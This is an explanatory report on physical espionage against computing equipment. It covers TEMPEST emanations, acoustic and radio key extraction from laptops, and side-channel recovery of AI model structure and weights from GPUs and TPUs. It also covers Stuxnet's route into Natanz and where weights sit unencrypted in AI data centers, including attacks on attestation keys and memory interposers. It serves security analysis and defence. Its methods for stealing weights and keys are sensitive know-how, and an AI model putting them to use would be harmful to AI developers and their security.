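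The nonlinear detectors that failed to find the typewriter bugs would also have missed the Great Seal bug, because it contained no semiconductors. Modern retroreflectors do, so a detector has a fair chance of finding one in a simple cable, which should have no semiconductors of its own. A keyboard's ordinary chips would hide the retroreflector from the detector.

If the factory installed the implant, the buyer may have no clean device to compare it with, as with Hezbollah's pagers. Kinugawa and colleagues suggest having several manufacturers assemble the same circuit board and comparing the boards' radio signals. That might suit a government with a few special devices. An office can more easily buy cables from a randomly chosen shop and look under its desks, where a tag like Wang and colleagues' would be visible.

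Shielding a room weakens both the incoming beam and the outgoing reflection. But a spy can also send the signal along a power or data line, as Kinugawa and colleagues note, so a shielded room needs filters on every wire that enters it. The shielding around an ordinary cable offers much less protection, because the implant can use that shielding as an antenna.

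## Reading machines from their stray signals

Every electrical machine gives off signals, and these sometimes reveal what it is processing. A spy who picks them up doesn't need someone to plant a retroreflector in the room. American engineers discovered these signals, known as compromising emanations, by accident during the Second World War. Governments then studied them in secret for about forty years before outsiders began to publish research on them.

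### A cipher machine on Varick Street

In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs was testing the 131-B2, a device that the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teleprinter messages. Each time the device moved on to the next character, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (an instrument that displays electrical signals) in a distant part of the laboratory. The researcher found that the spikes revealed the message. *TEMPEST*, a declassified NSA history, reports that Bell, which had sold the device to the military as secure, then had to admit that it wasn't.

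The Army's Signal Corps didn't want to halt its encrypted communications in the middle of a war over a laboratory curiosity, so it told Bell to prove the danger. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the street from a Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text that the center had been encrypting. They didn't have to break the cipher because, as with the Moscow typewriters, the text existed in readable form inside a machine.

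Bell then built a version of the device with metal shielding and filters on its wires. The enclosure trapped heat and made the machine hard to operate and repair, and the Army would have had to send every machine back to be modified. The Signal Corps turned it down and instead told commanders to control an area about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. Taken literally, that area extends only 50 feet in each direction, and Bell had just read a machine from 80 feet away.

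After the war, people left, the files were lost, and the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it in the same device. The CIA could read the plain text from a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters mostly fixed the leak through the wires but did nothing about the radio signals, so a new policy required stations to control the area for 200 feet in every direction. Officials chose 200 feet because they thought it was the most that the majority of stations could manage. A station that couldn't do this had to get a waiver or run at least ten teleprinters at once to hide each signal among the others.

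The NSA and its predecessor then tested every other cipher machine, and all of them radiated. In one attempted fix, engineers made a teleprinter's switches all operate at once, so each character produced one spike instead of five. But the size of the spike still depended on the character, and analysts could read it quickly.

### Embassies and a Japanese hospital

The Americans soon had reason to think that others knew about the problem. In 1954 the Soviets published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters produced less interference. In 1962 an American officer in Japan was walking around the 200-foot zone of his small cipher center when he noticed an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport, with wires running through the wall. One antenna on the hospital's roof pointed at the cipher center, while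 the television antennas around it pointed at Tokyo. The hidden antenna was gone by the next day, so nobody could prove what it was for.

Cipher machines also make noise that eavesdroppers can record. The NSA's testers found that a microphone usually had to be in the same room as the machine, because even a sheet of paper in front of a keyboard could spoil the recording. Ordinary soundproofing tiles made eavesdropping easier because they removed echoes. Searchers found microphones suitable for recording the machines in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow, though they were probably planted to record conversations.

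British intelligence used this method against the Egyptian embassy in London in 1956, during the Suez crisis. The sound of the rotors in the embassy's cipher machine revealed part of its setting, leaving codebreakers far fewer possibilities to try. Accounts differ on who did it and how. RAND credits the CIA and places the microphones in an office below the embassy. *Physical Key Extraction Attacks on PCs* (Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues, 2016) cites the memoir of Peter Wright, a former MI5 scientist, for a British operation that listened through a tapped telephone. Wright took part, so his version is more believable.

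In the same memoir, Wright describes finding a faint second signal in encrypted French diplomatic traffic in 1960. It was the unencrypted text, which had leaked onto the outgoing line. The CIA had found a similar leak in 1951.

### Why machines radiate and why repetition helps

The magnetic field around a steady current stays in place. When the current changes, the field changes too, and some of the energy leaves as a radio wave. Wires, cables and metal cases act as antennas. A digital machine's currents change constantly because it handles bits by charging and discharging tiny parts of its circuits. Changing eight bits takes a bigger pulse of current than changing one, so the strength of the pulse depends on the data.

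The same pulses disturb the machine's power supply and can travel from there out through the wall socket. They also make some electronic parts vibrate, producing a faint, high-pitched whine that changes with the computer's work.

Modern chips run to the beat of a clock signal, and a radio wave at the clock's frequency can carry the information much as an AM radio station carries music. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, describe the signal from a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, with this formula:

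s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

Here f is the clock frequency, φ is a fixed timing offset, and A(t) is the strength of the wave, which varies with the data. A receiver can tune to f and keep only A(t). The GPU in the experiment had a clock frequency of 2,565 MHz, but the receiver recorded a band only 2 MHz wide, which ordinary software-controlled radios can also record.

The signal is usually much weaker than the surrounding noise. But if the machine repeats an operation many times, an eavesdropper can line up the recordings and average them. The signal is the same in each one, while the noise is random and partly cancels out. Averaging n recordings reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of n, so a hundred recordings make it ten times weaker. Bell's engineers didn't have this advantage on Varick Street, where they could record each character only once.

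Screens are good targets because they redraw the same picture about sixty times a second. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published the first unclassified paper on the subject. He showed that someone with an ordinary television, a directional antenna and an amplifier could read a computer screen from several hundred meters away.

Digital video is harder to recover from stray signals, just as it is with retroreflectors. In *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024), Fernández and colleagues trained a neural network to turn the stray signals from HDMI cables back into pictures. The share of letters that came out wrong was more than 60 percentage points lower than with earlier software. A spy may therefore not need a retroreflector to read an HDMI screen.

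### Taking keys from laptops

A cryptographic key is worth more than a screenful of text because it can open everything encrypted with it. Researchers had long been able to extract keys from smart cards and other small devices. Extracting them from a laptop is much harder because its processor is fast and does many things at once.

Genkin and colleagues got around this by making the computer amplify its own leak. They attacked GnuPG, a free encryption program, by sending it specially built encrypted messages. Some email programs pass incoming messages to GnuPG automatically, so the victim didn't have to do anything. Each message tested one bit of the secret key. The first step of the calculation left the message unchanged if the bit was a 1 and altered it if the bit was a 0. This difference affected a small piece of code that ran repeatedly during decryption, so a tiny change in one step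 became a change in the whole computation, slow enough for cheap equipment to detect.

The team extracted a 4,096-bit key, which is long by ordinary standards, within an hour using only sound. The attack worked from 10 meters with a microphone and parabolic dish, and from 30 centimeters with a mobile phone. Radio was faster, and LEISec, the researchers' laboratory, reports taking keys in a few seconds from 50 centimeters with a consumer radio or a USB receiver. The team could also measure small changes in the voltage of the laptop's case by touching it with a bare hand or from the far end of a 10-meter cable plugged into the laptop.

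In *ECDH key-extraction via low-bandwidth electromagnetic attacks on PCs*, Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2016) later recovered a newer type of key within seconds from a laptop in the next room, through the wall. They combined recordings of several dozen decryptions and used about $3,000 of laboratory equipment. For older types of key, they had already built a $300 device small enough to fit inside a pita.

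These attacks worked against particular versions of one program, whose developers have since changed the code to carry out the same sequence of operations whatever the key is. This makes decryption slower, but it removes the pattern the attackers were looking for without modifying the hardware.

### The structure and weights of AI models

An AI model's structure, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers of calculation, is much easier to detect from afar than its weights. Each layer keeps the chip busy in a distinctive way for a noticeable time, whereas a single weight affects only a few tiny calculations among billions.

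In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recovered the structures of unfamiliar models from five types of consumer GPU without touching the computer. Their receiver fit in a 20-liter backpack and needed an average of 0.12 seconds of signal. At the usual test distance of 1 meter, the attack correctly identified the type of layer for 97.6% of the running time and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. A concrete wall made little difference. Accuracy in identifying layers was still above 86% at 5 meters but fell to 42.3% at 7 meters.

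Xiao and colleagues imagine a spy dressed as a maintenance worker walking down the corridor outside an AI company's office. The attack could work on a developer's desktop if the spy had trained the system on a similar GPU. When the researchers trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, average accuracy for layers fell to 70.5%. A large language model is also usually spread over many GPUs whose signals overlap. The researchers suggest using several antennas to separate the signals, but they haven't tried it.

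*TPUXtract* (2025) recovered the layer settings, but not the weights, of models on a Google Edge TPU, a small AI chip, by measuring stray signals at the chip's surface. SciTechDaily reported this as stealing and replicating AI models with 99.91% accuracy, which makes it sound as if the researchers had copied whole models.

To get weights, an attacker has to work backward from the calculations. In *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), the attacker opens a Jetson device, a small Nvidia computer for products such as drones and cameras, and places a probe close to the chip. The attacker knows the inputs and guesses the value of one weight. Each guess implies how many bits will change at a certain moment, and the right guess should match the probe's recordings best. Collecting the recordings for one version of the attack took ten days. There were about 15 million of them, according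 to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). Computing each weight then took five or six minutes.

*Kraken* improved on this by modeling groups of calculations that run at the same time. With a probe over the chip, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, using an average of about 100,000 recordings per weight. They set most of the inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time. An attacker can't do that with a language model, because the model converts words into fixed lists of numbers before the first calculation.

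Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at a consumer GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights. The antenna was 1 meter away, behind glass. After two million recordings, they tried to identify three weights, assuming for each that they already knew seven neighboring ones. The right value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They say that exploiting this leak is "not yet practical," but the experiment shows that information about weights gets out of the computer's case.

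| Experiment | Machine | What it recovered | Position of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genkin and colleagues, sound | Laptop | Encryption key | 10 meters away |
| Genkin and colleagues, radio | Laptop | Encryption key | In the next room |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Model structure | Up to 6 meters away |
| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Model structure | At the chip's surface |
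| *BarraCUDA* | Nvidia Jetson | Weights from some layers | Close to the chip, with the device open |
| *Kraken*, near | Nvidia Jetson | 288 weights | Directly over the chip |
| *Kraken*, far | Consumer GPU | Clues to three weights | 1 meter away, behind glass |

### Why whole models are so hard to recover

An attacker who can extract some of a model's weights may still be unable to extract them all, even with many recordings. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested this in a simulation that gave the attacker noise-free recordings. Fewer than ten recordings were enough to recover a key from AES, the most common modern cipher. Extracting a simple eight-layer network took 5,000, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition model from about ten years ago with 21 layers to extract, even 200,000 recordings and more than $5,000 of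 computing were not enough.

One reason is that a cipher scrambles its data thoroughly, so each guess at the key gives a different prediction, whereas an AI model discards detail as it works toward an answer. The data reaching its deeper layers therefore varies less, which leaves the attacker less to compare. Another reason is rounding. AI chips usually store numbers with limited precision, so when a small number is added to a much larger one, the difference between two possible weights can disappear, and the attacker then can't distinguish them from any recording.

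Realistic noise made the attack much less accurate. Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulated noise to the *BarraCUDA* measurements and gave the attacker 12.24 million recordings of a trained model. The attack recovered about a third of the first layer's weights exactly, and less than 2% of the second layer's. *BarraCUDA* reported better results, but it used random weights instead of a trained model's and gave the attacker the correct values of the earlier weights at each step.

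A thief might settle for an approximate copy, which Qaiss and colleagues found takes far fewer recordings than an exact one. They also found that recovering even a few layers reduces the data needed to retrain the rest. Some companies adapt a public model by changing only a small set of weights, so a thief needs to steal only those. These shortcuts don't help much with a leading company's model, because it has far more layers and all its weights are secret.

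### A key in a fraction of a second

Even if every weight leaked perfectly, a thief would need a long time to collect them all. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 254 years to collect at 1,000 bits a second, or 93 days at a million bits a second. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits a second.

These rates overstate how fast an attacker could extract weights. The attack in *BarraCUDA* took five minutes of computing per weight. At that pace, one computer would need about 9.5 million years to recover a trillion weights, and even a million computers sharing the work would need almost a decade.

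RAND reports that many people think it is infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. RAND thinks a spy could instead steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. A thief with a decryption key would still need a hacker or an insider to get a copy of the encrypted weights. The company can also replace a stolen key if it notices the theft in time.

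A slow channel is also enough to steal other valuable secrets that are just as short, such as passwords and some of the training techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss. RAND cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers identified typed passwords from the sound of a keyboard, recorded through a phone's microphone.

### Distance, shielding and filters

The simplest defense is to keep strangers away, because signals weaken with distance. But a safe distance depends on the attacker's equipment. Xiao and colleagues' backpack receiver stopped being useful between 6 and 7 meters, but a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna worked from more than 10 meters.

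Metal shielding does more, and Horvath and colleagues say it would solve the problem of leaks at a distance. Bell's enclosure overheated a single cipher machine, and AI servers produce far more heat, so shielding the room probably makes more sense than shielding each computer. Signals can still leave along power lines, telephone lines and water pipes. A shielded room needs filters on its power supply that let the current through but block the fast changes that carry information. Secure sites also keep wires that carry unencrypted data away from wires that leave the building, because a signal can jump between neighboring wires.

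Another approach is to hide the signal among others, which was the point of running ten teleprinters at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy models on the same GPU, or jamming its signals, though jamming could also disrupt the office Wi-Fi. A busy data center already hides individual signals to some extent, but its operator shouldn't rely on that, since an attacker can average repeated measurements or use several antennas.

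None of this does much against someone who can put a probe on the chip. Software can make the attack harder by mixing the secret values with random numbers or shuffling the order of the calculations, though this slows the program down. When the *BarraCUDA* researchers reported their attack to Nvidia, the company acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. That advice is reasonable for a data center but of little help to a company that sells drones, which has little control over who handles them after the sale.

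### How worried to be

RAND's experts disagreed about side-channel attacks more than about almost any other method. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a model's inputs from an Edge TPU, but in *Leaking at the Edge* they consider such physical attacks "not feasible in cloud or data center environments." Genkin and colleagues think most attackers wouldn't bother with side channels, since ordinary software is so easy to break into. But the leading AI companies are trying to make their software harder to break into.

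The case for more worry is that secret research can be years ahead of published research. Bell's discovery came 42 years before van Eck's paper, so anyone who judged the danger from published research in 1980 would have badly underestimated it. Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, gives an example from codebreaking in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Academics discovered a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by the mid-1970s, when the NSA already knew about it.

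An intelligence agency may well have better antennas and receivers than any university, which would extend the range of attacks on screens and keys. Better equipment alone is much less likely to let it read whole models, because Qaiss and colleagues' attack failed on ResNet-18 even with perfect recordings. The agency would also need a better method of analysis, and outsiders can't rule out that it has one.

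## Break-ins and recruited insiders: embassy code rooms and Natanz

A spy who can get into the room with a cipher machine doesn't need to pick up its stray signals from outside. For decades the CIA kept a unit of burglars who broke into foreign embassies to copy or steal their codes. Getting inside mattered even more at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant, because its control computers were air-gapped. Somebody had to bring in Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged the plant's centrifuges, and it is still unclear who did.

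### The CIA's embassy burglars

The CIA had set up the unit by 1955, and its members called it the Shop. The agency left it out of even its classified telephone book. Most of what is publicly known about the Shop comes from the case of Douglas Groat, its best lock picker, who quarreled with his superiors and went to prison. Smithsonian Magazine's *The CIA Burglar Who Went Rogue* draws on interviews with 25 people, more than a dozen of them former CIA officers, so its account doesn't rely on Groat alone. The CIA declined to comment.

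Some embassies protected their messages with one-time pads, booklets of random numbers that a clerk uses once and then discards. A properly used pad makes a message practically unbreakable, except to someone who has a copy of the pad. An embassy that found a booklet missing or a seal torn would switch to new pads, so the Shop had to copy pads without being noticed. It needed photographers and experts in "flaps and seals," the craft of opening and resealing documents without leaving a mark, as well as safecrackers and a specialist in disabling alarms.

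In a radio interview carried by WFSU (2012), Groat said the agency's records credited him with about 60 operations. A typical operation began with long surveillance. The team watched who used the building and where they went afterward, took photographs, and trained the CIA officers stationed in the city.

Groat's last break-in, in June 1990, took two hours after months of planning. The target was a South Asian country's embassy in a Middle Eastern capital. The CIA had recruited one of the embassy's diplomatic staff, who was supposed to be alone in the building around noon. Six officers were waiting in a car when the local CIA station radioed them that a cleaning lady had arrived. They sat there for an hour, "white faces in a car in daytime," as Groat put it, until she left.

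The recruited diplomat let them in through the back door. Groat picked the code room lock and opened the safe within 15 minutes, having practiced on a similar model in the United States. His colleagues photographed the code books and one-time pads, resealed them and put them back exactly as they had been. The driver took the photographs to the American embassy, which sent them home by diplomatic pouch, so the burglars didn't have to carry them through the airport the next morning. Unlike the GRU team in The Hague, the burglars had no diplomatic cover and risked prison or execution if caught.

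Even so, a cleaner's schedule nearly ruined the operation. Groat usually scouted a target himself, but his superiors told him there was no money for the trip, so he relied on the local CIA station. He complained to the agency's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, who found the complaint had merit. Cleaners can also be a threat to the building they work in. At one bank, people posing as cleaners planted keyloggers.

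### A stolen safe and bugged computers

The Shop once broke its rule of leaving no trace. According to two CIA sources, Groat led a team to Kathmandu in 1989 to steal a cipher machine from the East German embassy. The CIA station arranged an official ceremony more than an hour outside the city and had all the foreign diplomats invited, which gave the burglars about three hours. They arrived in latex masks that made them look Nepalese, forced the front door with a pry bar and carried the whole safe out to a van.

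The East Germans were bound to notice the theft, and would presumably have changed their ciphers. But the CIA and the NSA had collected thirty years of encrypted East German messages, which the machine would have let them read. A theft that the victim discovers at once can therefore still be useful if the thief has stored old traffic. The team did its part well, but the intelligence behind the operation was wrong, and the safe contained no cipher machine.

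The Shop also altered equipment. Around early 1991, Groat helped bug the computers in an Asian country's embassy in Scandinavia. In September 1992, after the CIA had taken him off operations and given him a desk with no work, he sent the country's ambassador three anonymous letters revealing the bugging. At least one letter ended up with the CIA, but the bugs suddenly went silent, so another had probably reached the ambassador.

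Groat later told the CIA that without a settlement he would advise foreign governments on protecting their codes, and he left letters offering his services at 15 consulates in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged him with espionage and extortion in 1998. He pleaded guilty to extortion and received a five-year sentence. A disloyal employee had helped the CIA enter one embassy, and the agency lost its access to another because one of its own staff betrayed it.

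### What had to get into Natanz

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design and kept breaking, but Iran could build them faster than they broke. The plant's control system shut off each failing centrifuge and let the rest run. Operators were used to seeing failures on their screens, which made sabotage easier to hide.

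McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, that the earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. When someone plugged a USB drive into an infected computer, the malware added itself to any Step 7 projects on the drive. Opening one of those projects on another computer infected that computer too. The malware could therefore cross an air gap on a drive that an engineer was carrying for an ordinary reason.

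Once on a computer, the malware checked whether the equipment matched Natanz, including the labels on the valves and the arrangement of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. If the equipment matched, the malware infected the controllers. It waited until the plant had been running steadily, which could take about 30 days, and then recorded normal readings. It then closed valves on most of the centrifuges and played the recording back, so the control system received normal readings while the gas pressure rose.

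Some of those equipment labels were public, but the other details suggest that the attackers had good inside information. The details don't show who supplied it.

### The mechanic and the engineer

In September 2019 Yahoo News reported that a mole recruited by the Dutch service AIVD had brought Stuxnet into the Natanz plant. The Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* published much the same account. In January 2024 it revised its account and named a different man, Erik van Sabben.

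| | 2019 account | 2024 account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An unnamed Iranian engineer | Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer |
| Reason to be there | Mechanic for a front company that installed equipment | Worked for a transport company in Dubai and did business in Iran |
| How Stuxnet got in | USB drive, directly or through another engineer | A water pump, according to one source, or a USB drive |
| Date | Around September 2007 | 2007 |
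| Basis | Four intelligence sources | Interviews with 43 people, 19 of them from the Dutch services |

In the 2019 version, reported in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*, the Americans and Israelis approached the AIVD in 2004. The AIVD set up two companies with Iranian employees, references and a record of past work. The first company failed because its setup made the Iranians suspicious. The second got the engineer into Natanz several times, and the Americans and Israelis used what he learned to adapt the malware.

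Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* reports that the mole may have infected another engineer's computer rather than plugging in the drive himself. That engineer would then have unknowingly passed on the malware while programming the control systems.

Van Sabben needed less of a cover story. He already did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there when the AIVD recruited him in 2005, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment* reports that his employer had shipped parts to Iran's oil and gas industry and said it knew nothing of any secret work.

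The two accounts agree that the AIVD recruited an engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, and that he had a believable reason to enter the plant. Their agreement provides less confirmation than two independent accounts would, because the same Dutch journalist, Huib Modderkolk, worked on both. If the 2024 account is right, the earlier sources were wrong about the agent's nationality or disguised it to protect him, so their other details deserve some caution.

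The water pump is the least convincing part of the account. Ralph Langner, the control-systems expert who analyzed Stuxnet, objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet," according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. The earliest version needed a Windows computer with Siemens software, and an ordinary pump has neither. A USB drive is more consistent with the code. The pump might have come with a control unit or a drive full of project files, but that is a guess. Michael Hayden, who led the CIA at the time, would not confirm the story because the details are still classified.

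News reports disagree on when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates. SecurityWeek puts the accident two weeks after the attack, while DutchNews.nl and Asharq Al-Awsat put it two years after. All three were summarizing the same investigation.

It is also unclear whether he knew what he was carrying. His family said he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, which suggests he knew something. But in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, legal researcher Wouter Scherpenisse points out that, by the newspaper's own account, the man may not have known. Scherpenisse adds that nobody can be certain the AIVD actively took part.

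The Dutch government has not settled the matter. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 880* (2024), a parliamentary record of written answers, the interior minister said he could never discuss intelligence operations or reports about them, whether accurate or not. Parliament's intelligence committee, the CIVD, questioned two ministers in private on January 18, 2024, and then saw no reason to ask further questions, according to its *Annual report 2024* (2025). The ministers may have persuaded the committee that the story was false, or that it was true and the service had acted properly.

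In 2008, two years before anyone identified Stuxnet, the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported that the AIVD had been running a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's arms industry. The AIVD had recently recalled an agent because it expected an American attack, according to the extract in Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008). The extract doesn't mention Natanz or a computer virus, but it makes a Dutch role more believable because nobody could have invented it to fit the later story of Stuxnet.

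### Spreading without an agent

The versions of Stuxnet from 2009 and 2010 could spread much further on their own. They copied themselves through shared network folders, through flaws in how Windows handled printing and file sharing, and through a default password in other Siemens software. The two known versions from 2010 also exploited a flaw in Windows shortcuts, so viewing the contents of an infected USB drive was enough to infect a computer, even if the user never opened a Step 7 project.

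The attackers released the later versions of the malware at five Iranian companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities, NL Times reports. The companies' staff could then unknowingly carry it into Natanz on their drives and laptops, so the attackers didn't need an agent in the plant for these versions.

But malware that spreads this freely also infects computers unrelated to its target. Stuxnet reached tens of thousands of machines around the world, and researchers discovered it in 2010. The earliest version was far stealthier. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that nobody would ever have discovered the earliest version without the later one.

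The attackers' reason for giving up this secrecy is uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* suggests that the agent's loss of access to Natanz may have led Mossad to use the malware more aggressively, against American advice. Langner thinks the attackers had become more interested in testing a new kind of weapon than in avoiding detection. The loss of access is the simpler explanation because it explains why they added those particular features, though both explanations may be true.

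The damage is uncertain too. The Jerusalem Post reports around 2,000 ruined centrifuges, while Erasmus School of Law estimates 1,000. Iran's then-president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with only "a limited number," according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors saw in 2009 could have had another cause.

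The later versions also switched from closing valves to changing the centrifuges' speed. McDonald and colleagues take this as a sign that the valve attack had not fully achieved its purpose. If they are right, the attack fell short even though an agent had successfully delivered the malware in 2007.

### How often air gaps fail

Attackers have repeatedly targeted air-gapped networks like the one at Natanz. The security company ESET counted 17 malware frameworks, or sets of tools, that states and other groups had used against such networks over 15 years. All of them relied on USB drives. A drive can carry malware into the network, and it can carry stolen files out if someone then plugs it into a computer with an internet connection.

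The count of 17 known frameworks probably makes USB drives look more dominant than they are. Antivirus companies are well placed to find malicious files on drives but would rarely come across a radio implant such as the NSA's COTTONMOUTH. Even so, the frameworks show that attackers can often rely on employees to carry data across the air gap.

Some air gaps also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks have about 300 unintended connections a year. This estimate is hard to judge without knowing how many networks it covers or how long each connection lasts. But the people who run classified networks have clear rules and strong reasons to follow them, so an ordinary company would be unwise to assume it does better.

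An air gap still helps. It forced the attackers at Natanz to find an agent or infect suppliers, and it made the malware hard to control once inside. But a working plant needs repairs and new software, so somebody has to bring things in. Rules for isolating model weights have the same problem.

### What would have stopped them

The embassy burglars needed a few hours alone in the building. In Kathmandu, one guard who stayed behind could probably have raised the alarm, but only with firm orders. In 1942 an American agent and her lover, the press attaché at the Vichy French embassy in Washington, used a romantic meeting there to explain her presence to the night watchman. She then signaled to a safecracker waiting outside.

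A rule that no employee could be in the embassy alone would have helped more than better locks, because the CIA would have had to recruit two people instead of one. The safe in the Middle East held Groat up for no more than 15 minutes. A stronger one might have taken him an hour, but the extra time doesn't matter much if nobody is coming to stop him. An alarm that rang at another site could also have worked, but the Shop had a specialist in disabling alarms, so someone at that site would have had to respond if the alarm went dead.

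At Natanz, the attackers needed years of preparation, detailed knowledge of the equipment, and someone with a routine reason to bring files into the plant. Iran's checks on suppliers kept out the AIVD's first company. But background checks are a poor defense against an honest engineer with an infected laptop, or an agent who doesn't know what he is carrying.

Antivirus software would not have recognized the 2007 version of Stuxnet, and Windows updates would not have blocked it because it didn't exploit any flaws in Windows. A ban on outside drives and laptops would have been more effective. Plant staff could have compared the project files they needed with trusted versions, since an infected project contained extra program files, and then copied them onto the plant's own equipment. That would have been slow, and useless if the trusted versions came from a front company. The plant could also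 have installed a few pressure gauges that didn't report through the controllers, because Stuxnet could not have faked their readings.

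## What physical access would give a spy in an AI data center

A spy in an AI data center might want to control its machines, as the saboteurs of Natanz did, but a copy of the model's weights is the more obvious target. The weights pass through several pieces of equipment between the storage drive and the chips that run the model, and what a spy could gain depends on which piece he or she can physically access.

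### Following the weights

When nobody is using a model, its files sit on storage drives. If the files are unencrypted, stealing one drive may be enough, because a model of a few terabytes fits on a single large modern drive. Otherwise the thief also needs the encryption key. Somebody would probably notice an empty slot in a running machine, but a failed drive waiting for disposal is easier to take.

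To run the model, servers fetch the weights over the data center's internal network. A leading model is spread over many chips, and the machines keep exchanging data as they work. The developer's software determines whether that data is encrypted. A tap on an unencrypted cable would copy whatever passes through it, but the spy would still have to get terabytes of data out of the building.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the rest of the route. The weights arrive in the server's main memory and then cross a connection called PCIe to the GPU. An ordinary server encrypts neither the memory nor the PCIe traffic. An earlier attack, Hermes, reconstructed neural networks perfectly from PCIe traffic alone.

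The weights cross the connection when the service starts and then stay on the GPU, so a spy would need to have such a tap in place before a restart, and it would have to be fast enough to record everything. It would also capture only the part of the model that goes to that GPU, which would be an eighth if the model were split evenly over eight GPUs.

The weights end up in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU's processor. They stay there unencrypted while the model serves users. The GPU rereads them for every piece of text it produces, and Jain and colleagues explain that encrypting them would slow this down too much. A thief could recover the weights from a raw copy of the memory, because the usual software stores them in long, unbroken blocks in a predictable order.

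HBM has no socket where a spy could insert a device, so the spy would have to probe the chip itself or get around its firmware, which seems much harder than tapping a cable. The chip's stray signals might also leak information, though nobody has publicly shown that they can reveal a whole large model.

Main memory and HBM lose their contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who carries away a whole server gets only the data on its drives.

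| Location of the weights | Ordinary server | With confidential computing | What hands-on access could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage drives | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | All the weights, if the spy also has any key needed |
| Network between servers | Depends on the software | Depends on the software | Pieces of the model as they pass |
| Main memory | Readable | Encrypted, with weaknesses | Weights passing through, or keys |
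| PCIe connection to the GPU | Readable | Encrypted | One GPU's share, when the service starts |
| GPU memory | Readable | Readable, but closed to unauthorized software | One GPU's share, for someone who can probe the chip |

### Confidential computing and attestation

A developer that rents servers has to trust the people who run them. Confidential computing is meant to reduce how much trust is needed. The processor encrypts the customer's part of main memory with keys that it keeps from the hypervisor, the operator's software that divides a server among several customers. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a customer's share of a server that runs as if it were a separate computer.

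Recent Nvidia GPUs extend the protection by encrypting traffic over PCIe and over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected in GPU memory too. This is true against other software, because the GPU blocks unauthorized programs from reading that memory, but the GPU doesn't encrypt the memory's contents.

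The developer also needs evidence that a distant machine really has these protections, which attestation provides. When the protected software starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement, and signs the result. The developer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches the right software. The GPU supplies its own signed report. The developer can withhold the key to the model weights until both the processor and the GPU have passed these checks.

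The secret key the processor signs with is therefore a better target than most files on the server. A spy who has it can make an unprotected machine look protected. If the developer then sends that machine the key that decrypts the weights, encryption no longer protects them.

Many developers don't use confidential computing. Jain and colleagues estimate that it adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent, and they say that most models serve users without it. On servers that don't use it, a spy who can reach main memory doesn't have to break any encryption.

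### A small board under the memory

In the autumn of 2025, three research projects defeated confidential computing with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor. The board can record or interfere with the signals that pass through it.

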